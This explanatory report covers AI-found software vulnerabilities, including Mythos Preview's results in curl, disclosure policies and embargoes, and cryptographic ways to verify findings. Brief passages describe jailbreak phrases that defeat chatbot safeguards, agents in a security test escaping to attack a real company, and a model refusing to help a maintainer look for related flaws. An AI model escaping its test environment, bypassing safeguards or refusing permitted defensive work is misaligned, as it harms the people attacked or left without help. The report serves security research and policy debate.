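The 94.2% figure comes from six security firms that Anthropic engaged, not from the maintainers. It includes bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic discloses this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

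curl's experience shows how much the definition can matter. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans important open source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs at all, and the last was the wrong way round: its proposed change would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The scanner was therefore right that something needed fixing in 41 cases (91%), but right about a vulnerability in only five (11%).

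That 11% doesn't apply to the dashboard. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings LOW, whereas its partners prioritize serious flaws, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as LOW. But the figure does show that a finding can be real without the software's maintainers considering it a vulnerability.

Anthropic's severity ratings need similar care. In April, its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and Carlini and colleagues suggested that, if this rate held, there would be over a thousand additional critical flaws. By May, reviewers had judged only 62.4% of the findings the model rated high or critical to be that serious. The rest were less serious or not real.

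The dashboard then gives 88% exact agreement across 1,868 findings, but this does not establish that agreement recovered, because the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It excludes findings that the reviewers rejected and probably many that they downgraded. Even within this favourable group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%).

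In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before it went out. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, and according to the dashboard, these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but others had asked Anthropic to slow down. The dashboard also lists 3,635 reports as "acknowledged", which means only that a maintainer replied to the report, possibly to reject it.

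Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%. This is strong evidence that the models found hundreds of real problems, and the count is probably low because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers are short of time, so the lack of a fix doesn't mean that the other 88% were false. The largest number on the dashboard, 37,966 candidates, has the least support because the firms had not reviewed about 31,600 of them.

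Anthropic's biggest claim in May was that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. The partners can check flaws in their own code, but Anthropic gave figures for only a few partners. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Cloudflare had found 400 serious bugs in its systems. Even if all of Mozilla's were serious, these bugs would make up less than 7% of the total.

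Public CVE records provide some evidence outside Anthropic's control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that high and critical CVEs from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The records don't show which model was responsible for the increase. When Mythos Preview was only four days old, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) put curl's report rate for the year so far at a little over double that of 2025.

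### Attempts to repeat the results

Stenberg wanted to try the model on curl, but the promised access never came, so someone who had it ran the scan for him. The report arrived on 6 May with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which, according to its notes on method, meant that the AI had reread the source code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that his team classified these as one vulnerability of LOW severity, one ordinary bug and three false positives, which described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation. The scan report also described about twenty other bugs, with few mistakes.

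Stenberg concluded that the hype was primarily marketing. He had seen no sign that the model was much better than the other AI tools he had used, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. He accepted that there were easier bugs to find when he used those tools, and that the model might do better on other software.

Later events partly vindicated Anthropic. On 15 September one of its researchers, Luna Tong, used OSS-Scanner to find and report a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a common web protocol. The report included a complete test environment, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. They rated it HIGH, the first curl flaw to receive that rating in almost three years. The May scan had covered HTTP/2 and found no memory errors, so if the flaw was already there, the scan missed it. A clean result from an AI scan is therefore weak evidence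 that a program is safe.

Stanislav Fort of the AI security company AISLE tested whether Mythos Preview was needed by giving the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. He reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models recovered much of the same analysis, and argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

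The main objection is that the small models had help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE told them which code to look at, described the vulnerability and hinted at the type of bug. Anthropic had also told each of its agents to concentrate on one file, so directing a model to a file is not unfair in itself, but describing the flaw is a much bigger advantage. Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on about a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system, where the model found a 27-year-old bug. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

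A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that even leading models failed to find these flaws when the security company Semgrep gave them no hints, and that AISLE's follow-up rediscovered only the simpler of two bugs. AISLE's original test is good evidence that small models can recognise a serious bug when someone points to it. To test fairly whether they can find one, researchers would need to run them across a whole program and count false alarms as well as hits.

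The dispute is about how much better Mythos Preview is than other models, and the number of vulnerabilities it has found can't settle that question. None of these experiments casts doubt on the showcased bugs.

### AISLE's and OpenAI's findings in curl

AISLE's own results in curl are easier to verify than Anthropic's totals. Stenberg credits the company with 35 published CVEs, more than any other person or group has found in the project. curl's maintainers accepted and fixed each one. None can have been rated HIGH, because Anthropic's was the only HIGH flaw curl had published since 2023. Anyone could also count AISLE's incorrect reports, which the CVE total leaves out, because curl publishes every report, valid or not, once it has dealt with it.

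OpenAI's record in curl is smaller. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. The work produced a list of 22 issues, one of which curl accepted as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The result shows how much sorting maintainers still have to do even after an expert has been involved, though one in 22 isn't an error rate because the issues varied in seriousness.

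OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says the company validates each flaw it finds in other people's software, and that a security engineer reviews the report for accuracy and reproducibility, including when an automated system found the flaw. Reports typically include steps to reproduce the flaw or, where possible, a proof of concept. These checks are sensible, but the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the policy doesn't commit the company to publishing the number of reports it sends or the number that maintainers reject.

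The policy is looser about timing. OpenAI does not commit to a strict publication deadline and usually waits for the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. The lack of a strict deadline puts less pressure on maintainers, but outsiders may wait indefinitely for the details they need to check a claim. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy.

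### Remedies and their drawbacks

Requiring a working proof of concept with every report would have stopped many of the false reports of 2025, but Stenberg says an AI can now produce a good one with "just a prompt or two". A proof of concept also shows only that a fault exists. Models often find combinations of settings that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. Anthropic's 45 findings in November came with working demonstrations, but 40 of them weren't vulnerabilities.

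If maintainers gave priority to reporters with a good record, newcomers would wait longer, and people with a bad record could still open new accounts, as curl found when it tried bans. A good record is also a weak predictor of the next report's importance. OSS-Scanner found curl's worst flaw in years in September but sent mostly minor bugs in November.

Automated reproduction would spare people the first step. It works well for memory errors, which standard tools can detect as a program runs. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 memory errors an earlier Claude model submitted to Firefox were real. But Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17%. Most of the others presumably involved no memory error, so these tools would miss them, and confirming them would take someone who knows what the program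 was supposed to do.

A proposed patch can save the maintainer work only if it is correct. A few of the patches in Anthropic's batch were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to read through an overlong report and write the fix. A hasty patch can also create more work, because researchers now use AI to search each new fix for mistakes and omissions.

Some remedies address the volume of reports. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) asks people who have found several problems to check how the project wants to receive them. curl also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and said curl had needed no emergency CVE numbers. He also admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. If Tong had found the HIGH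 flaw in July, she could not have reported it through the usual channel.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report suspected LOW and MEDIUM flaws publicly on GitHub. Outsiders can read each report, follow the team's assessment and argue for a different verdict. This is a useful check on maintainers, who are judging their own code and have a reason to reject reports when overworked. Stenberg says he intends to reject more reports. Attackers can also read about a flaw before users have a release that fixes it, so curl still handles HIGH and CRITICAL flaws in private.

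## Whether publishing details helps attackers more than defenders

curl handles its serious flaws in private because anyone who reads the details can use them. Users can install a fix or switch off the faulty feature, and criminals can attack the users who don't. Security researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about which group gains more, and they have tried three policies. Under *secrecy*, the finder and the software's maker (the *vendor*) keep the flaw to themselves. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes everything at once, whether or not a fix exists. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The period in between is the *embargo*.

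### Three policies and their history

The best argument for secrecy is that many attackers rely on flaws that other people have found. If nobody else was going to find a flaw, publishing it causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened, mostly against people who are slow to install updates.

Supporters of full disclosure reply that a finder can't know who else has found a flaw, and that vendors have little reason to fix it quickly if the public doesn't know about it. Their main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, where subscribers posted flaws in detail. Many subscribers were frustrated with vendors and with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which then generally published nothing until a fix was ready.

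The case for coordinated disclosure is that a fix can be released when the flaw is announced, but this requires everyone with advance notice to keep the embargo. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, describes how the security company Semgrep used advance notice of a serious flaw in November to add protections to its product. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

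Coordination also needs a way to handle vendors who never fix a flaw. In October 2000, Hernan announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that CERT/CC would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not it had been patched, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period.

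Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, started in 2014 with a rule that vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published its details. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team has changed the rule several times since.

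| From | Project Zero's rule for publishing details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | After 90 days, or sooner if a fix was available |
| 2015 | The same, with up to 14 extra days if the vendor had scheduled a fix |
| 2020 | After 90 days, even if the vendor had fixed the flaw earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after a timely fix, otherwise after 90 days |
| November 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not |
| February 2027 | After 60 days, fixed or not |
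| January 2028 | After 30 days, fixed or not |

Google's Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period after a controversy over unfixed Apple and Microsoft flaws that it had published, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). By the time the team changed its policy in 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline, according to Security Magazine. Willis (2021) then announced that the team would wait 30 days after a flaw was fixed before publishing details, to give users time to install the fix.

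*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) abandons that delay because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates "a false sense of secrecy". The overall deadline is shrinking because attackers are more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Another, practical reason is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

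If a vendor took 47 days to fix a flaw, Project Zero would have published the details on day 77 under its *90+30 policy*. Under the current rule, it would publish them on day 90. From 2028, it will publish them on day 30, 17 days before the fix. Project Zero is phasing in the change because vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose users in this way, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

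Deadlines seem to influence vendors. Of 2,131 flaws, Project Zero had published only 95 without a fix by July 2025, and one vendor had become 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years. But the team acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority over other people's, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws with no deadline.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, gives fix times for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors apparently use most of the time they get, which is an argument for giving them less, though it is harder to say how much less. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws that outsiders reported, so at that pace more than half of those fixes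 would miss a 30-day deadline. Fixes for reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days.

### A simple model of attacks

Suppose attackers use a secret flaw *a* times a day, and systems would stay exposed to it for T0 days. Publication raises the rate to *b* attacks a day but shortens the exposure to T1 days. It reduces the total number of attacks when

b × T1 < a × T0

If there is one attack per day under secrecy (a = 1) and systems stay exposed for 200 days (T0 = 200), secrecy leads to 200 attacks. If publication raises the rate to 10 attacks per day (b = 10), it leads to 150 attacks when systems stay exposed for 15 days and 300 when they stay exposed for 30. Publication therefore leads to fewer attacks than secrecy only if systems stay exposed for less than 20 days.

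Many organisations are much slower than that. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports Moody's finding that flaws attackers were known to be using took a median of 87 days to patch. With T1 = 87, publication would help in this example only if it raised the attack rate by a factor of less than 2.3. Strictly, the model requires the mean exposure time, which is probably longer than the median because some systems are never patched.

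The same arithmetic shows when an embargo is worthwhile. Suppose the vendor needs 30 days to write a fix and users then need ten days to install it. A public flaw attracts ten attacks a day, as before. The last column assumes attackers find the flaw so easily that secrecy doesn't change the attack rate.

| Policy | Total attacks if a = 1 | Total attacks if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy for 200 days | 200 | 2,000 |
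| Full disclosure, then 40 days of exposure | 400 | 400 |
| Coordinated disclosure with a 30-day embargo | 130 | 400 |

Compared with full disclosure, the embargo prevents 270 attacks in the first column and none in the second. If public pressure also got the vendor to finish in 15 days instead of 30, full disclosure would lead to 250 attacks, which is more than under the embargo in the first column but fewer than under the embargo in the second.

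In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues in effect that software has moved towards the second column. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, and taught new members that they owed something to researchers who reported flaws confidentially. Now maintainers and attackers can both use a model to find the same flaws, so confidentiality protects users less. It probably still protects them from attackers who don't search for flaws themselves, but how much that helps depends on how many such attackers remain.

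The model gives every attack equal weight, so a spy using a secret flaw against a ministry counts the same as a criminal breaking into a home router. Publication also tends to shift harm from a few chosen targets to a larger number of people who haven't patched. A school with no security staff may be worse off even when the total number of attacks falls. Once a flaw is published, nobody can observe its T0, so any real calculation depends on a guess about how long the flaw would have stayed secret.

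### What researchers have measured

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla tried to test whether looking for flaws improves security. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, finding and fixing them should gradually leave fewer for attackers to discover. Rescorla examined records of published vulnerabilities and found no clear sign that the number of remaining flaws was shrinking. If it wasn't, an attacker was unlikely to have found any particular flaw independently, while publishing it exposed everyone who didn't patch.

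This was a serious challenge to disclosure, but it depended on the data and software studied. Ozment and Schechter (2006) did find a decline in the rate of vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual attention. The assumption that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders is also weaker now that attackers can run similar models on the same code.

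Using records from CERT/CC and another source, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance were constant over time, an expected wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. This is the best evidence that publication reduces at least the vendor's part of T1.

An earlier study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. So *b* can exceed *a* even under coordinated disclosure, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

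Project Zero used to argue that its disclosures made little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually covered only one of the several steps an attack needed, and anyone able to build the others could probably have found another flaw. That argument was plausible when building the other steps took weeks of expert work. Silvanovich's reasons for the new policy suggest that the team now thinks attackers need less time.

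### Is AI shortening the time to exploitation?

Published figures on how quickly attackers use a flaw are hard to reconcile. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU security rules, uses the Zero Day Clock, a dataset of exploitation dates, to argue that the time attackers take has collapsed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses a list of exploited flaws kept by the security company VulnCheck. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Google's Mandiant, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Rapid7.

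| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median days from disclosure to first exploit | 771 for 2018, 0 for 2025–2026 |
| Garrity | Median days from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Kutscher | Mean days from patch to exploitation | About −7 in 2025 |
| Pogorelec | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% |
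| *SoK* | Median days from a CVE record to listing as exploited, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

The most dramatic figures on how quickly attackers start using flaws are the least reliable evidence of a trend. Attackers have had eight years to start using a flaw from 2018, but a flaw from 2026 can appear in the data only if they started within months. Attackers would therefore seem to be getting faster even if nothing had changed. *SoK* avoids this problem by giving every flaw the same 90-day window, and it finds no noticeable shortening in the time attackers take. It could still miss a change if attackers now take weeks to start using the kinds of flaws that used to take them a year.

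In VulnCheck's data, the median age fell by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, close to the figures Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months, and a list with more new flaws will have a lower median age. The fall may therefore reflect the supply of flaws more than the speed of attackers.

Mandiant's negative number means that, on average, attackers struck a week before a patch existed. Secrecy had already failed for the flaws exploited that early. But Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and *Certifying Ghosts* also acknowledges that its data do not prove AI caused the change.

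Individual cases from later in 2026 provide better evidence. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, recount a campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents compromised the first victim within four hours and 395 organisations in 48 countries in total, half of them schools. They used a cheap model that anyone can download.

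The flaws in that case had been public for four days, which is ordinary by *SoK*'s figures, but the amount one person could do in a few hours stands out. In October, an embargo failed outright when attackers tried to use two leaked PHP flaws 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

*SoK*'s data stop in mid-July, before either case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. However, Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. AI has clearly made some attacks faster and cheaper. It had not clearly shortened the typical time to exploitation by mid-2026, but it may have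 done so since.

### A framework for publishing AI research

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether AI researchers could borrow their publication rules from computer security. In their framework, they first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, which they call *counterfactual possession*. They also consider whether attackers could understand the research and use it. Publication is most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves.

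Both questions apply to defenders too. How much defenders gain also depends on how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than rely on the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway.

Software flaws are usually easier to fix after publication than flaws in physical locks. A software vendor can often write a patch in weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse was similarly hard to fix. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone,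 and no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, although its other benefits might still justify it.

They were writing about AI as a weapon against society. Weaknesses in the models themselves are a mixed case. Anyone can copy and paste a phrase that gets chatbots to ignore their safety rules, so the Goldilocks zone includes people with no technical skill. The developer can block that phrase within hours on a model it hosts, which is faster than most software updates, but nobody can update every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

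The bigger difficulty is that a complete fix may not exist. Blocking one phrase doesn't block its variations, and when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most of the defences failed nearly every time. An embargo makes sense if it ends with a fix. If only a partial fix is available, the developer can still use the time to make attacks harder, but there is no clear date on which publication becomes safe.

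Weaknesses can also carry over to other models. Zou and colleagues (2023) developed attack phrases on downloadable models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots, though far less often on Claude 2 than on others. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes coordination as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?", and for a shared weakness the answer could include every major developer. Project Zero usually declines to share reports beyond the vendor because wider sharing led to more leaks and slower patches. But a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed when the details become public.

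Ordinary coordinated disclosure therefore works for a narrow weakness in one hosted model. For a general method with no complete fix, permanent secrecy would be a mistake too, because companies would keep trusting defences that don't work. The framework points towards publishing the method's success rate and the kinds of defence it defeats, but withholding the working phrases. Even without the phrases, a company that knows its filter is unreliable can limit what its AI agent is allowed to do.

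### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

The debate that prompted the framework began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security. The comparison was loose because responsible disclosure in computer security gives a vendor time to write a patch, and no vendor was writing one during those nine months.

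Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. They did show that people with their skills could probably have obtained such a model without OpenAI releasing it. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to such arguments that a delay can still stop less skilled attackers, who couldn't have built the model themselves. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could equally mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

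Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. Software can be patched, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria a head start is more useful here than it was for GPT-2.

The results are difficult to judge. Garrity counted 23,019 reported findings from the programme, of which 126 had become published CVEs and one had been exploited. He thinks the danger was overhyped. But attackers can hardly exploit flaws they haven't found, so a successful restriction would also produce a low count. Flaws credited to AI of any kind were exploited at about the same rate as all flaws, 1.3%, which suggests they are not especially attractive to attackers once public. It is also hard to compare the chosen companies with others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) classes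 36.3% of the chosen companies' CVEs since 2024 as types that AI finds readily, compared with 19.8% at 26 other firms.

Restriction also keeps the model from defenders outside the group. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes repairing a web library for the programming language OCaml in August. Claude Fable refused to help look for related flaws because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several. An attacker could have made the same switch. Restriction gives the group a head start only while other models are clearly worse, and maintainers are known to have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

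### How much detail to publish

Someone who finds a flaw can choose how much to publish, from a statement that it exists to a working exploit, and each level of detail helps different people.

| Level of detail | Who benefits among defenders | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Users and managers, who can prepare for an update | Very little |
| The affected system | Companies that build on it, which can press for the fix | A place to look |
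| The class of flaw | Users who can switch off a feature, and developers who may have made the same mistake | A much narrower search |
| Indicators of compromise | Victims, who can find out whether they were attacked | A warning to the attackers involved to change their methods |
| A working exploit | Testers, who can confirm the flaw and check the fix | A ready-made attack, even for the unskilled |

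In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The aim was to help companies that use other firms' components in their products and often hear about fixes late. The security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

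Madhavapeddy's experience a year later makes the first three levels look less safe. Knowing roughly what the OCaml flaw was about, he pointed an AI agent at the code, and it produced an exploit in under a minute. He then posted the proposed fix publicly, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. Scanners try common attacks on public websites all day, so the requests could be a coincidence, but the agent's result is harder to dismiss. Madhavapeddy also cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour of a flaw is now enough to produce an exploit.

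A hint about a flaw reveals more when the program is small. The OCaml library is small enough for a model to search the relevant part quickly, while an attacker told only of "a flaw in Android" has millions of lines of code to search. Willis's alerts are therefore probably still harmless for large products, but naming both a small program and the class of flaw now comes close to publishing the flaw itself.

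Withholding the exploit delays attackers less than it used to. In another case Madhavapeddy cites, attackers tried to use a flaw nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. Nine hours is still useful to a company with staff on duty. Project Zero publishes proofs of concept, and argues that they rarely work as attacks without much more effort and that defenders need them to test their protections. The second argument has held up better than the first. Once users have had a reasonable time to update, the benefit to testers usually outweighs the help to attackers, who can often generate their own exploit by then.

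Indicators are the exception in the table because they reveal little about how to attack anyone else. The usual reasons for an embargo barely apply to them, unless publishing them would disrupt an investigation or expose a victim.

### The cost of silence

Publication also benefits people who never used the affected system, a benefit the attack model omits. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and the victims of its models' break-ins might never have learned of them.

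Another developer could check its own records without seeing the exploit. It only had to know that agents in a security test had escaped and attacked a real company. The danger of publishing an exploit is therefore no reason to hide the incident.

Companies still keep most attacks private. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department figure that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. AI companies have the clearest evidence of how attackers use their models, but they publish it when it suits them. They also can't see an attacker who runs a downloaded model, as the one behind the August campaign did. The public found out about that campaign because GreyNoise counted the victims and published the result.

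## Ways to check a finding without publishing the dangerous part

GreyNoise could publish its count of victims without publishing the attack, but the best evidence for a finding is often the dangerous part, such as the input that crashes a program or the phrase that gets past a model's safeguards. A publisher can still give outsiders something to check by using cryptography, keeping a record that nobody can change unnoticed, or showing everything to someone outsiders trust.

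### Hash commitments

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint, or to make two files with the same fingerprint. A researcher can therefore publish a report's fingerprint in March, for example, and keep the report secret until June, when readers can check that it matches the fingerprint.

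1. The researcher writes the report: "Program X, version 2.1, crashes when an image has a height of zero."
2. The researcher adds a long random value, 7f3a…c9, to the end of the file.
3. The researcher runs the whole file through the hash function and posts the fingerprint, b41e…07, in public.
4. After the fix in June, the researcher publishes the report and the random value. Anyone can hash them and see whether the result is b41e…07.

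Without the random value, an attacker could guess the report. If it follows a standard form, the attacker could list every combination of 700 popular programs, 50 versions and 1,000 common faults. An ordinary computer could hash all 35 million possible reports in about a minute and look for a match. With a 128-bit random value, the attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each possible report.

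A match in June proves that this exact report existed when the researcher posted the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real, because anyone can fingerprint a false report too. The researcher may also never open the commitment. A dishonest researcher could commit to 100 different guesses and open only the one that came true, so commitments are much more useful on a public list where the unopened ones stay visible.

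Anthropic keeps such a list for flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries, each with a fingerprint of the details of one finding. An entry shows only the fingerprint and a date until Anthropic tells the maintainer about the flaw. Anthropic then adds the severity ratings, and it names the project and the class of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays on the list with a note.

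Anthropic doesn't say how many entries it had opened. The public CVE records and GitHub advisories on the page cover 98 separate findings, which suggests that it had opened at least 1.3% of the list. The figure may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory. The list covers only about a fifth of the candidates the models had found, so readers can't use it to check the rest.

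The dates are weaker evidence than the fingerprints. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. To prove that Anthropic knew of a flaw by a certain day, someone would need an independent copy of the page from that day.

### Proving that a flaw exists without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. This person puts both balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to a friend and asks if they were swapped. A friend who couldn't tell the balls apart would be right half the time, and would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, the colour-blind person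 can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

For software, the statement to prove is "I know an input that makes this program do something forbidden". *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for proving it. The system translates the public program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer with two extra flags. The first turns on if the run breaks the computer's own rules, and the second if the program does something forbidden, such as writing outside the memory it was given. The prover then shows that some input turns on the second flag but not the first. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work, which was part of a $12 million project announced by the software company Galois in *Project Fromager* (2020).

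Cuéllar and colleagues tested the system on three known flaws, including Heartbleed, which let strangers read private data from servers running the encryption library OpenSSL. The last column comes from Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*.

| Program | Time for the proof, 2023 paper | Data exchanged | Time by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB | 1 min 33 s |
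| FFmpeg, a video tool | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB | 10 min 29 s |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB | 7 h 45 min |

These requirements are manageable for a serious flaw, although the 2023 tests ran on a machine with 128 processor cores. The proof also requires two computers to exchange messages, so it convinces only the party who takes part, and a finder would have to repeat it for every sceptic. Maintainers had fixed all three flaws years earlier, so the tests don't show whether a reluctant vendor would act on such a proof.

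A second DARPA-funded team, from Trail of Bits, modelled a small processor used in household devices. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes how the team proved, without revealing its method, that it could open a smart lock. The statements to be proved ranged from 86 MB to 1.1 GB, and a desktop computer took 23 to 256 seconds to check one.

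The main restriction is that a program must be able to detect the forbidden behaviour. Memory errors fit well. Heartbleed was harder because nothing in OpenSSL marks a password as secret. Cuéllar and colleagues had to add labels recording which data belonged to which connection, and the verifier has to agree that the labels are right. The easiest cases are programs that hold money on a blockchain. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proving that a hidden series of transactions would drain a program's funds, a loss that the blockchain's records would show.

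This kind of proof doesn't work for many weaknesses in AI models, because no program can reliably decide whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody build a weapon. A researcher could prove that a particular classifier rated the answer as dangerous, but readers would then have to trust the classifier. Even for ordinary software, maintainers may need to see the input to judge whether a proven memory error is a vulnerability.

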